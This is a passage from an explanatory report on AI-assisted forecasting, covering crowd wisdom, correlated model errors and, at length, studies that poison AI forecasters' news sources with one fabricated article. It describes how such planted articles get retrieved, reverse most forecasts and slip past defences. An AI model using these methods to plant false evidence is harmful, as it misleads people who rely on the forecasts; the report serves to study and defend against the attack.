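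Nearly a thousand participants were enough to show that individuals improved on these questions, but six questions were too few to show what happens to crowds, because each group produces only one median per question, however many people are in it. By a simple sign test, the crowd result would be statistically significant only if all six medians got worse. If a shared assistant really made the crowd worse on three questions in four, the chance of that would be 0.75⁶, or about 18%. The paper's 95% interval for the good assistant's medians is 0.51 to 0.53, but dropping one question moved the figure from 0.52 to 0.11, so the interval can't include the uncertainty that comes from having so few questions.

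The experiment also can't show how assisted people compare with people who have no chatbot, since everyone had one. Xu and colleagues point out that it doesn't isolate why people improved. The reason affects how much a crowd's forecasts would still vary. If participants copied the assistant's numbers, their errors will have become more alike, but a crowd could keep most of its diversity if the conversation made people think harder about what they already knew.

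### Metaculus before and after ChatGPT

Experiments that force people to use an AI don't show whether forecasters' habits have changed in practice. Spiro, who found highly correlated errors in three language models, also looked for signs that people had adopted those errors. He used 179 Metaculus questions that were open when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. For each, he compared the crowd's last forecast before 1 November with its first after 1 February 2023 to see whether the crowd had moved toward what the models would predict.

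The crowd's forecasts had moved toward the models', with a correlation of 0.20. But news arriving over those months could push people and models toward the same correct answer without either influencing the other. After allowing for movement toward the eventual outcome, Spiro estimated that the crowd had closed 2.3% of the gap between its old forecast and the models', so a crowd at 40% would have moved 0.7 percentage points toward a model at 70%. The estimate was not statistically significant (p = 0.36), and its 95% interval ran from 2.7% of the gap away from the models to 7.3% toward them.

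The study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Based on the paper's standard error, an 80% chance would take about 1,300 questions, so Spiro's suggestion that about 500 would be enough for a proper test looks too low.

The timing would be a problem even with more questions, because the second reading came only about two months after ChatGPT's release, when few forecasters can have built it into their routine. The three models did not yet exist in February 2023, so nobody could have consulted them. Spiro also found no change in the variance of the crowd's forecasts, but the crowd's forecast is a single figure for each question, so it can't show whether individual forecasters had become more alike.

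Spiro's third study calculated how far models overestimated the chance of a yes in each of five subjects, and how far the Metaculus crowd did so before and after ChatGPT's release. The correlation between the models' biases and the crowd's fell from 0.87 before the release to −0.28 after it, whereas it should have risen if people were copying models.

A correlation across five subjects is very weak evidence. It has to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant, so even the first figure falls just short, and a test of the change between the two periods found no significant difference (p = 0.92). The later period had only 60 questions. In technology, the crowd went from overestimating by 25 points to underestimating by 8, but the later figure is an average over eight questions and could easily be wrong by 20 points. Spiro suggests that technically minded forecasters may have learned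 to correct for AI's mistakes, but chance explains the result equally well.

The Metaculus crowd also had little reason to defer to the models, since its Brier score on Spiro's questions was about half the best model's (lower is better). Human forecasters have more reason to defer now that the best AI forecasters roughly match skilled people, so a similar study of the years since 2024 would be more informative.

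### Analysts and diagnosticians

Financial analysts are a good group to study because they publish thousands of forecasts of company earnings, and investors rely on the consensus. Research from before the AI boom shows how sharing a source can affect them. In *Financial Data Providers and the Diversity of Market Opinions*, Coleman and Dyer (2024) used the sources cited in 595,642 analyst reports from 2008 to 2017 to work out which data services each brokerage subscribed to. They compared pairs of analysts who covered the same company.

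Analysts who used similar data services made similar forecasts. A one-standard-deviation increase in the overlap between their services was associated with a 14.67% increase in the similarity of their estimates, and the pattern held when the overlap changed because an analyst moved to another brokerage. The consensus forecast tended to be more accurate when the analysts behind it used more diverse services. Practitioners had told Coleman and Dyer that the choice of service should make no systematic difference, since all the services repackage the same company filings.

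The effect was weaker among star analysts, who probably hear more from company managers in private. This fits the wheat example, in which the crowd is accurate because individual members know things that others don't.

One of those data services, FactSet, added a generative AI tool called Mercury in December 2023, at no extra charge to its subscribers. *Generative AI for Analysts* (Xue, Zhang and Zhu, 2025) compared reports that cited FactSet with reports that relied on other services, before and after the change. The FactSet reports began to draw on 26% more sources and cover 24% more topics, but their forecasts became less accurate relative to those in the other reports. The decline was concentrated among analysts who were short of time, such as those revising forecasts for several companies on the same day.

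A statistical model given the same information showed no such decline, so Xue and colleagues attribute the decline to limited human attention rather than poorer information. They could see only whether a report cited FactSet, not whether the analyst had used Mercury. Still, their finding suggests that AI help does not always improve an individual's forecasts.

The share of reports citing FactSet rose from about 25% to nearly 50% after the tool arrived. If Coleman and Dyer's result still holds, that concentration should make analysts' forecasts more alike and the consensus less accurate, though it might not if analysts use the time they save to visit factories and question managers. This remains a guess, because Xue and colleagues' published findings cover the content and accuracy of reports but not how similar the forecasts were.

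An experiment on cancer diagnosis found that AI help can make people's errors more diverse. In *Tool and Trainer* (2025), participants who worked without AI got 67.8% of diagnoses right on average. Their majority votes were right 70.5% of the time, compared with the 75.6% expected if their errors were independent, so they were making many of the same mistakes before any AI helped them.

Groups without AI scored 47.1 on the study's measure of shared errors, and groups that used AI during diagnosis scored 25.7. People who had AI help were more accurate individually, and pooling their diagnoses improved accuracy by more than pooling did without AI. One explanation is that the AI corrected mistakes that many people shared, so the remaining errors varied more from person to person. That could happen in forecasting too, if the AI supplies a basic fact that most of the crowd overlooks. It is less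 likely if the AI's forecast draws on the same commentators as everyone else's.

### What earlier research says about influence

A similar problem can arise without AI when people see one another's estimates. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Jan Lorenz and colleagues had people answer factual questions and revise their estimates after seeing others' answers. The estimates converged, but their average did not become more accurate. People still became more confident, apparently because they took agreement as evidence.

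Later studies found that social influence can make judgements more accurate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites a 2018 experiment by Joaquin Navajas and colleagues in which one minute of discussion in small groups was enough to beat the average of independent judgements. It also cites a 2019 study in which influence made crowds more accurate and less polarised on politically charged questions.

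Discussion can make a group's average estimate more accurate by spreading information and letting people explain why an answer is wrong. Joshua Becker and colleagues found in 2017 that group estimates improved when everyone had similar influence over the others, but were more likely to get worse when a few central people dominated. *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy* (2024) lists their study among the replies to Lorenz. An AI that everybody consults is more like a dominant person than an ordinary member of the group.

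The same list includes a study by Zhi Da and Xing Huang that is especially close to the wheat example. They worked with Estimize, a website where users forecast company earnings. Users who looked at more public information, including other people's forecasts, became more accurate, but the site's consensus became less accurate because they put less of their own knowledge into their forecasts. When the researchers hid other users' forecasts for randomly chosen stocks, the consensus improved. This is better evidence than a laboratory quiz that the effect can occur among people making real forecasts. However, what Estimize users shared was human opinions, and an AI with new information might help more.

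### Recovering the crowd's own knowledge

Crowds could avoid the problem by never consulting AI, but they would lose the information in its forecasts. *Enhancing the Wisdom of AI-Assisted Crowds*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, proposes a correction that keeps both the AI's information and the crowd's own. The correction compares the crowd's average forecast before and after people see the AI's forecast. It then moves the second average back toward the first if the AI has had too much influence, or further away if the AI has had too little.

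The paper derives its procedure from a Bayesian model of how people and AI combine information. The wheat example gives a simplified version:

Corrected forecast = initial average + (best weight / actual weight) × (assisted average − initial average)

Suppose the crowd's initial average is 40 million tonnes, the AI forecasts 70 million, and everyone gives the AI a weight of 0.5, so the assisted average is 55 million. If people's errors correlate at 0.2 and the AI's error variance is 1, the best weight for the crowd to give the AI is about 0.17. The corrected forecast is then 40 + (0.17 / 0.5) × 15, or about 45 million. Its error variance is about 0.17, compared with 0.30 for the assisted average and 0.21 for the crowd without AI.

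When people give a good AI too little weight, the correction moves the average toward the AI's forecast instead of away from it. If the AI's variance is 0.25 but people give it a weight of only 0.1, the assisted average is 43 million. The best weight is about 0.45, and the corrected forecast is about 54 million.

In three laboratory experiments, the INSEAD procedure was at least as accurate as the AI alone and the crowd, with or without AI assistance, and often more accurate. The simplified version also requires someone to estimate how accurate the AI and the crowd are and how much people's errors overlap. Those estimates require a record of similar questions, which a company forecasting next month's sales may have but a government forecasting a war will not.

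The correction depends on recording each person's forecast before they see the AI's. Without those records, nobody can tell how much the AI influenced them. In the example, an assisted average of 55 million could come from an initial average of 40 million and a weight of 0.5 on the AI's forecast, or from an initial average of 50 million and a weight of 0.25. The corrected forecast would be about 45 million in the first case and 53 million in the second. Asking people afterwards what they would have said is a poor substitute, because the AI's answer may distort their memory.

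Some other methods have similar requirements. *Leveraging Collective Advice-Taking Behavior to Infer Accuracy* also starts with people's estimates before advice, and uses their response to the advice to identify a more accurate subgroup. The INSEAD method resembles earlier work on forecasters who share information but have no track record. *Neutral Pivoting* (Rilling, 2024) traces that approach to a 2019 paper by Asa Palley and Jack Soll, who adjusted a crowd's average using what each member expected the others to say.

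An organisation could also make people's errors less alike by giving them different assistants. Suppose the 100 people with unrelated errors in the earlier example were divided equally among four AIs, each with a variance of 1. The variance of the assisted average would fall from 0.25 to about 0.07 if the AIs' errors were unrelated, or to about 0.16 if they correlated at 0.5. Both are still far worse than the crowd's variance of 0.01 without AI. *Metawisdom of the Crowd* (Atwell and Twyman, 2023) likewise warns that groups may not benefit from helpful information if everyone attends to the same information in the same way.

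*Promoting Erroneous Divergent Opinions Increases the Wisdom of Crowds* tests the more extreme idea of pulling part of the crowd toward a low number and part toward a high one so that their errors cancel. This might improve the average, but few people would want an assistant that deliberately misled them.

Recording people's forecasts before they consult the AI is cheaper, but those forecasts are useful only if people reached them on their own. Someone who has been reading AI summaries of the news has already been influenced by the AI. Public platforms have even less control over this, since a forecaster can open a chatbot in another window before entering a forecast.

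## Fabricated news in a forecaster's sources

Almost anyone can publish on the web, so someone who wants to move an AI forecast can try to change the evidence behind it. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) tests a simple way of doing this, in which an outsider who knows only the question publishes one false news article before the forecast date. The outsider has no access to the model, can't see its searches and never learns whether the article had any effect.

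The preprint, from November 2026, covers 183 questions about share prices and 308 prediction-market questions about sports, politics and economic releases. The simplest forecasters in the study make one forecast from five passages of news. Zhang and Stadie ran them with models from five companies: GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.7 Flash, GLM-5.3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Claude Sonnet 5. They also rebuilt two leading systems, the AIA Forecaster and xAI's entry on ForecastBench, from published descriptions. The AIA Forecaster has a supervisor that reviews the work of ten search agents, and xAI's entry averages eight forecasts. Stadie helped write the original report on the AIA Forecaster.

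The researchers collected genuine news from two-week periods in 2026, froze it in private archives, added the false articles and had the forecasters search there, so nothing false went onto the web. The researchers measured separately how often a search found the false article and what a forecaster did after reading it.

### After the forecaster reads the article

For the second measurement, the researchers skipped the search and put the article at the top of the five passages. They then looked at forecasts that had originally gone against the article, such as a forecast that a share price would rise when the article gave reasons to expect a fall. The simple forecasters reversed their forecasts to match the article in 82% of these cases on stock questions and 74% on prediction-market questions. The rate was 88% for politics, 83% for economic releases and 51% for sports.

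Some forecasts would have reversed anyway, because repeated runs differ. When the researchers reran the stock forecasts without the false article, 17% reversed. Many of the original forecasts were also close to zero, so a small change could turn a predicted rise into a predicted fall. But on 83 questions where the original forecast was strong enough to act on, one false article still reversed about 76% of forecasts.

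New information should change forecasts, so Zhang and Stadie also tested genuine articles that the forecaster had not yet seen. On stock questions, a genuine article changed 22% of decisions about whether a stock would go up, go down or move too little to act on, while a false one changed 64%. On prediction-market questions, genuine articles changed 17% and false ones 52%. The extra document therefore accounts for only about a third of the effect. The comparison is imperfect because the false articles reported dramatic events tailored to the question. A true report of an equally dramatic event might have moved the forecasts just as far, and justifiably, so the forecasters' mistake was to treat invented events as real.

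In one example, xAI's system predicted that Disney's share price would rise 1.4% over the next five days, with seven of its eight forecasts pointing up. Then its search found an invented report that the US Federal Trade Commission had fined Disney $2.5 billion. The system now predicted a fall of 2.4%, with seven of the eight forecasts pointing down. One of the explanations listed the fine first among several new risks, ahead of a patent ruling and hot weather at Disney's Florida parks.

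The effect was weaker for forecasts further ahead. On stock questions from ForecastBench, the article reversed 72% of opposing forecasts about the next seven days and 54% of those about the next thirty. The rates apply only to well-made fakes. For the stock questions, the researchers kept only articles that had already moved another model's forecast in the intended direction, and one of them read every article before using it.

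### How often a search finds it

On stock questions, a single search found the false article in 17% of runs. At least one of the AIA Forecaster's agents found it in 88% of runs, and xAI's system found it in 90%. Searching from many angles normally makes a forecaster better informed, but also more likely to find a planted article.

The 74% to 82% reversal rates above come from forecasters that read only five passages, so it would be wrong to multiply them by this 90%. Each agent in the larger systems reads about 22 passages, so one false article has less influence. Even with the article forced into every agent's first search results, the AIA Forecaster reversed only 54% of opposing stock forecasts. The table shows the results when each system did its own searching. In each cell, the first figure is how often the system found the article, and the second is how often an opposing forecast reversed,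 whether or not the system had found the article.

| Questions | Single search | AIA Forecaster | xAI's system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks | 17%, 33% | 88%, 33% | 90%, 41% |
| Sports | 23%, 16% | 88%, 22% | 85%, 26% |
| Politics | 33%, 31% | 98%, 63% | 97%, 74% |
| Economic releases | 28%, 30% | 89%, 46% | 83%, 57% |

The single search and the AIA Forecaster had the same reversal rate on stocks, but most of the single search's reversals happened by chance. About 20% of its opposing forecasts reversed even when the search did not find the article. On politics, the elaborate systems did clearly worse.

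The underlying model also mattered a great deal. In the forced test, the AIA Forecaster reversed 54% of opposing forecasts when it ran on GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GLM-5.3 Flash, and 96% when it ran on Grok 4.20.

These retrieval rates may be lower on the real web. Each archive held only about 3,000 to 4,500 short passages, and a commercial search engine might rank an unknown site low or never index it. Zhang and Stadie did not test this, because it would have meant publishing false financial news.

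In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, the reporter Thomas Germain describes a harmless stunt in which he posted an article on his personal website ranking himself first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating the claim. According to Futurism, the trick targets topics where a chatbot has to search the web because its training data contains no answer.

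Searches are less likely to return a planted article when the topic is well covered. When Zhang and Stadie asked whether a price would be above a certain level on a given date, searches returned the false article only 5% of the time, because many genuine price reports ranked above it. Customers who want forecasts on obscure questions have less of this protection.

### Why the models could not tell

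Asking a model whether an article is genuine can catch fabricated news, but it can also lead the model to reject genuine news. Zhang and Stadie showed four of the models one passage at a time and asked whether it was fabricated. The models flagged 98% of the false passages, but also 46% of the genuine ones. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 68% of the genuine passages, and GLM-5.3 Flash flagged 20%.

Such a test would be nearly useless as an alarm, because false articles are rare. If one passage in a thousand were false, the models would flag about 470 genuine passages for every false one:

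(0.457 × 999) / (0.979 × 1) ≈ 466

Fabricated news is hard for a model to detect because its training data includes neither real events from after its training ended nor invented ones. The models could still tell the two apart to some extent. They identified the false passage 94% of the time when told that exactly one of the five was false, but nobody can give that hint to a forecaster in actual use.

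The models also rarely raised doubts while forecasting, even though the prompt for stock questions warned that the evidence might be unreliable. Another language model reviewed the explanations and judged that 95% of the simple forecasters' answers relied on the invented event. Only about 6% of the answers included any doubt that the event had happened.

The AIA Forecaster's supervisor did better, noting in 29% of the attacked runs that the event rested on a single report or was missing from other coverage. It could do little about this, because the design lets it replace the agents' average only when it is highly confident in a different forecast. It replaced the average in 10 of the 300 runs where the researchers forced the false article into the search results, and in 15 of the 180 runs where the system did its own searches. Of those 15 changes, 11 moved the forecast toward the false article.

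In reality, Disney would deny a false report of a $2.5 billion fine and journalists would check with the regulator, but the frozen archives contained no such corrections. The closest substitute was a second invented article that pointed to the opposite outcome. Adding it cut the share of forecasts that followed the first article from 86% to 44%. A prompt denial might therefore remove much of the effect, and might work better than the second article because it addresses the false claim directly.

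However, the conflict did not make the forecasters more cautious. The share of forecasts too small to act on fell from 68% without any false articles to 31% with two contradictory ones. For Texas Instruments, one forecaster predicted a rise of 4.0% when an invented supply deal came first in its input and a fall of 6.5% when an invented lawsuit came first. Most explanations mentioned that the reports disagreed, but a customer who looked only at the predicted number would miss this.

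### When average accuracy hides the harm

On the 183 stock questions, the simple forecasters got the direction right 48% of the time without the false article and 52% with it, a difference within the margin of error. The average conceals two large changes:

| Direction of the false article | Questions | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turned out right | 96 | 46% | 86% |
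| Turned out wrong | 87 | 50% | 15% |

The forecasters had in effect adopted the attacker's guesses, which were right about half the time. Someone who checked only the forecasters' overall accuracy would not have noticed this.

This happened partly because the forecasters' original accuracy on short-term share prices was already about that of a coin toss. If the accuracy of a forecaster that is normally right 70% of the time shifted to 86% and 15% in the same way, its overall accuracy would drop to about 50%. A customer would notice that after a few dozen questions. But an attacker is more likely to care about one forecast than about dozens, and one extra mistake in a hundred lowers accuracy by only one percentage point.

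### Smaller models and a larger archive

Two months earlier, Lu and Zhang (2026) had reached similar conclusions in a preprint, *The Corroboration Illusion*. They used 500 resolved questions from ForecastBench and a much larger archive of 17.4 million news articles. Their forecasters ran on small open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, far weaker than those in commercial systems.

One false article supporting yes moved 56% of forecasts that had been below 50% to above 50%. When the models repeated the forecast without an article, 12% crossed 50%. Five false articles moved 74% of forecasts from no to yes. But five balanced articles on the same topic also moved 30%, because these small models raise their estimates whenever they read more coverage. The false content therefore accounts for about 44 of the 74 percentage points.

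In one case, a forecaster put the chance that the cryptocurrency company Tether would become insolvent in 2025 at 15%. The forecaster's estimate rose to 95% after it received five invented reports about Tether's finances, but Tether did not become insolvent.

Lu and Zhang also found that the publisher's name made almost no difference. The same articles moved forecasts by 21.5 percentage points when labelled as coming from major news agencies and by 21.2 points when labelled as coming from obscure sites. The forecaster summarises each article in bullet points before making its prediction, and the summaries may have left out the publisher's name. A human reader would normally trust a Reuters report of a bankruptcy more than the same claim on an unknown blog.

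A more careful forecaster, instructed to rely on how often similar events happen and to keep only the five most relevant articles, was easier to mislead. These changes improved its Brier score from 0.250 to 0.184 (lower is better), but they also gave the false articles more influence, because the model rated the false articles, which were written for the question, as more relevant than genuine ones. On average, 3.7 of the five articles it kept were false, compared with 4.1 of up to ten for the ordinary version.

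When five false articles opposed this forecaster's original view, its Brier score worsened from 0.18 to 0.37. Even 0.18 was a poor score. The answer was yes to 15% of the questions, and someone who gave that probability every time would have scored 0.127. Market prices scored 0.074. The size of the damage is therefore weak evidence of how much false articles would harm a good forecaster.

The effect also depended on which answer the fabricated articles supported. Five articles supporting yes on every question raised the score to 0.43, but five supporting no improved it slightly, to 0.177. Most answers were no and the forecaster had been overestimating yes, so the false articles supporting no moved its forecasts in the right direction. Here too, an average score is a poor test of whether someone has tampered with the evidence.

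### What defences achieve and cost

Zhang and Stadie tested two defences. In the first, the model discards passages it considers false before making a forecast. In the second, the system splits its archive into eight parts, makes a separate forecast from each and reports the median. A single false article is in only one part, so it can affect only one of the eight forecasts.

Both defences worked against a single planted article. The filter cut the reversal rate from 74% to 23%. Splitting the archive cut it from 82%, when all eight forecasts used the article, to 14%, when only one did. With both defences in place and the system doing its own searches, one planted article reversed 11% of opposing forecasts, close to the 9% that reversed when the researchers reran the undefended system with no false article.

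The cost appears on ordinary days, when nobody has planted anything:

| Defence | Decisions changed by the defence | Decisions changed by just running the system again | Genuine passages discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 27% | 18% | 34% |
| Split archive | 21% | 9% | None |
| Both | 29% | 9% | 39% |

A forecaster that discards 39% of the genuine news it retrieves loses much of what its customers pay for. In the test, the filter alone removed 47% of the fresh genuine articles. With the filter, only 37% of the forecasts that had been strong enough to act on stayed that strong and kept the same direction. Splitting the archive reduced the forecaster's response to a genuine new article by about a third. Neither defence measurably lowered accuracy, but small losses would be hard to detect because the forecasters' accuracy was already close to chance.

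Using both defences also takes 48 model calls per forecast instead of one, which may be acceptable for an important decision. A more serious obstacle is that only a company with its own news archive can split it up, and the leading systems search the open web instead.

Lu and Zhang found that accepting articles only from the 2,000 most common publishers stopped false reports from unknown sites without hurting accuracy. Making a separate forecast from each article and taking the median almost eliminated the effect of a single false article, and also improved the ordinary forecaster's Brier score from 0.250 to 0.222.

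Both teams showed that an attacker who anticipates any one of these defences can get around it, and that an attacker can weaken even Zhang and Stadie's combination of defences with enough effort. The defences still make an attack harder, which may be enough to protect a forecast that few people have reason to manipulate.

The most promising remedies have not been tested. Zhang and Stadie suggest a rule that gives less weight to an event reported by only one source, so that the supervisor's doubts would affect the forecast. This would need no extra model calls, but it would also discount an accurate scoop until other outlets confirmed it. They also suggest tracing each forecast to the passage that determined it. A customer could then check one report by hand instead of reading a list of 212 sources.

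### Tampering outside the laboratory

The real incidents below show that people tamper with information when money or politics depends on it, and that the tampered information often comes from reputable sources. None of these incidents is known to have targeted an AI forecaster.

The clearest case involves the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a think tank in Washington whose daily map of the fighting in Ukraine is a standard reference for journalists and officials. Polymarket, a site where people bet on real-world events, used the map to settle a contract on whether Russia would capture the town of Myrnohrad by 15 November 2025. Polymarket's published rules counted the town as captured if any part of a particular intersection was shaded red on the map by the deadline, even if Russia later lost control.

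404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* reported that someone edited the map to show a Russian advance to the town. Polymarket paid out, and the advance disappeared from the map. ISW (2025) called the edit unauthorised, apologised, and said that staff had removed it before work began the next morning. It did not mention betting. 404 Media reported that the advance was on the map by the morning of 15 November, but ISW dated the edit to the following night.

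According to Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout*, people had staked $1.3 million on the contract, and some winners made profits of up to 33,000%. At that profit, they had paid about 0.3 cents for each dollar they won, so the market price implied about a 0.3% chance of a Russian capture. ISW removed a researcher's name from its maps, and an unnamed source said the think tank had fired him. ISW did not confirm the firing, and nobody has publicly proved why the edit was made or who profited from it.

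An AI forecaster that read the altered map and predicted a yes would have been wrong about the war, even though the contract resolved that way. Its forecast would have been useful to a trader but could have misled an aid organisation with staff near Myrnohrad. Filtering out unknown publishers would not have helped, because the false information came from ISW, a widely trusted publisher. ISW has since added a notice to its map that shows when edits are still under way.

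Physical measurements are vulnerable to tampering too. In April 2026, the temperature recorded at Charles de Gaulle airport in Paris jumped unexpectedly on two days, and Polymarket users who had bet on the jumps won. Betting on those days was more than double the usual volume (Insurance Journal, *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets*, 2026). The French weather service inspected the sensor and complained to the police (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*). One trader deleted their account after local meteorologists ruled out a natural cause (NPR, 2026). When these reports appeared, the police had not established what happened.

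A month earlier, bettors pressed a journalist to change a published news story. Emanuel Fabian, the military correspondent of The Times of Israel, had reported a missile impact in central Israel on a day when they had bet there would be no strike. *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill* (Fabian, 2026) describes their death threats against him. At least one person offered him a share of the winnings, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Fabian considered giving in, but left the story unchanged and went to the police. If he had changed it, forecasters would have found a false report by a named correspondent in an established newspaper.

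Such pressure may grow as people bet more money. Meduza (2025) counted nearly 100 active Polymarket contracts on the war in Ukraine in mid-November 2025, with almost $100 million at stake.

False announcements moved prices before AI forecasters existed. Zhang and Stadie cite a fake offer to buy the cosmetics company Avon, which someone filed on the US regulator's website in May 2015. Avon's shares rose 20% that day. In September 2021, a fake press release announced that Walmart would work with the cryptocurrency Litecoin, whose price rose about 30% before Walmart denied the story. Human traders can be fooled too, but an AI forecaster would add to the problem if it responded faster than people, or if its customers assumed it had checked the news.

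### Propaganda and chatbots

The best evidence about planted news on the live web comes from audits of ordinary chatbots. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites for reliability, reported that a Moscow-based network of websites called Pravda aimed to influence chatbots rather than persuade readers directly (Axios, *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds*, 2025). NewsGuard found that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers.

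Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) got a much lower figure in *LLMs grooming or data voids*. They put 13 prompts to four chatbots several times from Britain and Switzerland, and 21 of the 416 answers, or 5%, supported a false claim. They criticised NewsGuard for using obscure prompts and for counting answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. Their study is small, since 416 answers to 13 prompts are much less informative than answers to 416 different prompts.

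The chatbots cited Pravda sites mainly in response to very specific prompts on subjects that reputable outlets had not covered. Alyukov and colleagues call such gaps data voids, and they argue that chatbots repeat propaganda because they find nothing better, rather than because Russia has successfully manipulated them. This is more reassuring for people who ask about major news than for users of AI forecasters, who often ask very specific questions about subjects with little coverage. A newly invented event also creates a data void, because no one has had time to check it.

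Later audits suggest that chatbots handle known falsehoods fairly well. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions about false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran (*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, 2026). The chatbots corrected the story about three-quarters of the time and failed less often than ordinary search results. The AI summaries above search results did worse than both. Google objected that the questions were unusual and that many of the supposed failures included useful context and links.

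The language of the sources also matters. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, tested 11 AI tools on ten false claims that favoured China. The tools repeated them 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% of the time in English. A forecaster that searches Chinese-language news to answer a question about Taiwan could pick up similar false claims.

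The chatbots that corrected three-quarters of false stories in NPR's test had a different task from Zhang and Stadie's forecasters, who reversed three-quarters of their forecasts. The stories in the test had been circulating for up to seven months, and NewsGuard had written fact-checks of them, so the chatbots could find evidence against them. The forecasters had only the false report and other news that did not mention it. An attacker who wants to move next week's forecast needs the false story to go uncorrected for only a few days.

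### One false report, many forecasters

AI forecasters from rival companies may search the same web, so one planted article can mislead several of them at once. Suppose such an article misleads each of three forecasters 30% of the time. If their mistakes were unrelated, it would mislead all three only 2.7% of the time (0.3³).

Now suppose that the article appears in the search results half the time, and that when it does, all three forecasters can find it and each has a 60% chance of believing it. Each forecaster is still wrong 30% of the time, but all three are wrong together 10.8% of the time (0.5 × 0.6³). If the first forecaster believes the article, the second has a 60% chance of believing it too, instead of 30%, so a customer who asks for a second opinion is more likely to get the same mistake than a correction.

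Using different models does not solve the problem of fabricated news. On prediction-market questions, the four models that Zhang and Stadie tested reversed between 73% and 77% of the forecasts that had opposed the false article after reading it. Lu and Zhang wrote their false articles with a model from one family, and the articles worked about as well on a forecaster from another. In a NewsGuard audit described by The Decoder, six out of ten chatbots repeated an invented story from the Pravda network about the speaker of Moldova's parliament.

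Checking that several outlets carry a story does not always help either, because outlets copy one another. In June 2025, The Telegraph and the Australian site News.com.au reported that mysterious Chinese transport planes had flown to Iran. The cargo airline Cargolux denied that any of its flights had entered Iranian airspace, but NewsGuard found that the widely repeated story had filled search results and that chatbots then presented it as fact. Instead of counting the reports, a forecaster would have needed to work out how many of the outlets had their own evidence.

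A false report could also affect forecasts after its publisher withdraws it. FutureSearch's final pass draws on earlier forecasts, and if one of those relied on a planted article, some of the error could carry over into later answers on related questions. Nobody has published a test of this.

Customers can't detect a shared vulnerability to fabricated news by comparing forecasters' past errors, because those errors were made on questions that, as far as anyone knows, nobody tried to manipulate. Two forecasters could make quite different mistakes for years and then both be misled by the same false report.

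## Trading agents built on the same models

Traders who use similar models tend to own the same shares. When one of them has to sell in a hurry, the others can lose money even if nothing is wrong with their forecasts. This seems to have happened in August 2007 to hedge funds that used computers to choose American shares.

The funds bought shares that their models ranked high and sold short an equal value of shares that the models ranked low. Selling short means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. A rise or fall in the whole market should hardly affect such a fund, because gains on one side offset losses on the other. But on 7 and 8 August, the funds lost heavily while the market rose. The following week, newspapers reported that some of the industry's most consistently profitable funds had lost 5% to 30% so far that month.

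Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, had no access to the funds' records, so they simulated a simple strategy of the same general kind. Each day, it buys shares that did worse than average the day before and shorts those that did better:

Weight on share i = −(1/N) × (share i's return yesterday − average return yesterday)

N is the number of shares. The table shows the strategy's returns without borrowing or trading costs.

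| Date in 2007 | Simulated strategy | S&P 500 share index |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 August | +0.50% | +2.42% |
| Tuesday 7 August | −1.16% | +0.62% |
| Wednesday 8 August | −2.83% | +1.44% |
| Thursday 9 August | −2.86% | −2.95% |
| Friday 10 August | +5.92% | +0.04% |

The strategy's daily returns had a standard deviation of 0.52% in 2006, so losing nearly 3% two days in a row was very unusual. Yet a rebound limited its loss for the whole week to 0.43%. A fund that cut its positions on Thursday would have missed that rebound.

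### How one forced sale led to others

Khandani and Lo trace the problem to falling profits. The simulated strategy earned an average of 1.38% a day in 1995 and 0.13% a day in 2007, partly because more money was invested in the same opportunities. Funds borrowed more to keep their returns up. They also built their portfolios by similar methods, so their positions overlapped, and few people realised how crowded they had become.

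Then a large fund or a bank's trading desk probably had to sell quickly, perhaps to cover losses on mortgage investments. Its sales lowered the prices of shares that other funds also owned. When it bought back the shares it had shorted, it raised the prices of shares that the other funds had also shorted.

Borrowing forces funds to respond to such losses by closing more positions. Suppose a fund has $100 million of its investors' money, owns $400 million of shares and has shorted another $400 million, so its positions are eight times its capital. If the shares it owns fall by 2% and the shares it has shorted rise by 2%, it loses $16 million. Its positions still add up to $800 million, but its capital is now $84 million. To get back to eight times its capital, it must close $128 million of positions, leaving $672 million. Those trades move prices against every fund that holds the same positions.

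Khandani and Lo called their account tentative because they inferred it from simulated returns and public data. Their follow-up, also titled *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (2011), used records of individual transactions. Its simulations pointed to a brief sell-off on 1 August and a longer one on the morning of 6 August. They also concluded that market makers, the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell, temporarily withdrew money starting on 8 August, which would have made each sale move prices more.

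The funds' models apparently kept working. The simulated strategy became profitable again after that week, and Khandani and Lo blame the sudden sale rather than a fault in the algorithms. Accurate models therefore don't protect funds from this kind of loss. Accuracy may even increase the danger, because a model with a good record attracts more money to the same trades.

### A market of language models

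Lo later helped test whether the same thing could happen with language models. Ross, So and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* that improving each trader can make the market less stable. They divide a trader's orders into a part that pushes the price toward the share's true value and a remainder. In a large crowd, the unrelated parts of the remainders cancel out, as they do with averaged forecasts. This leaves a variance equal to the correlation between traders times the variance of one trader's remainder.

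Suppose a better model halves each trader's variance from 1 to 0.5 but raises the correlation between traders from 0.3 to 0.8. The variance of the average across a large number of traders then rises from 0.30 to 0.40, even though each trader is steadier.

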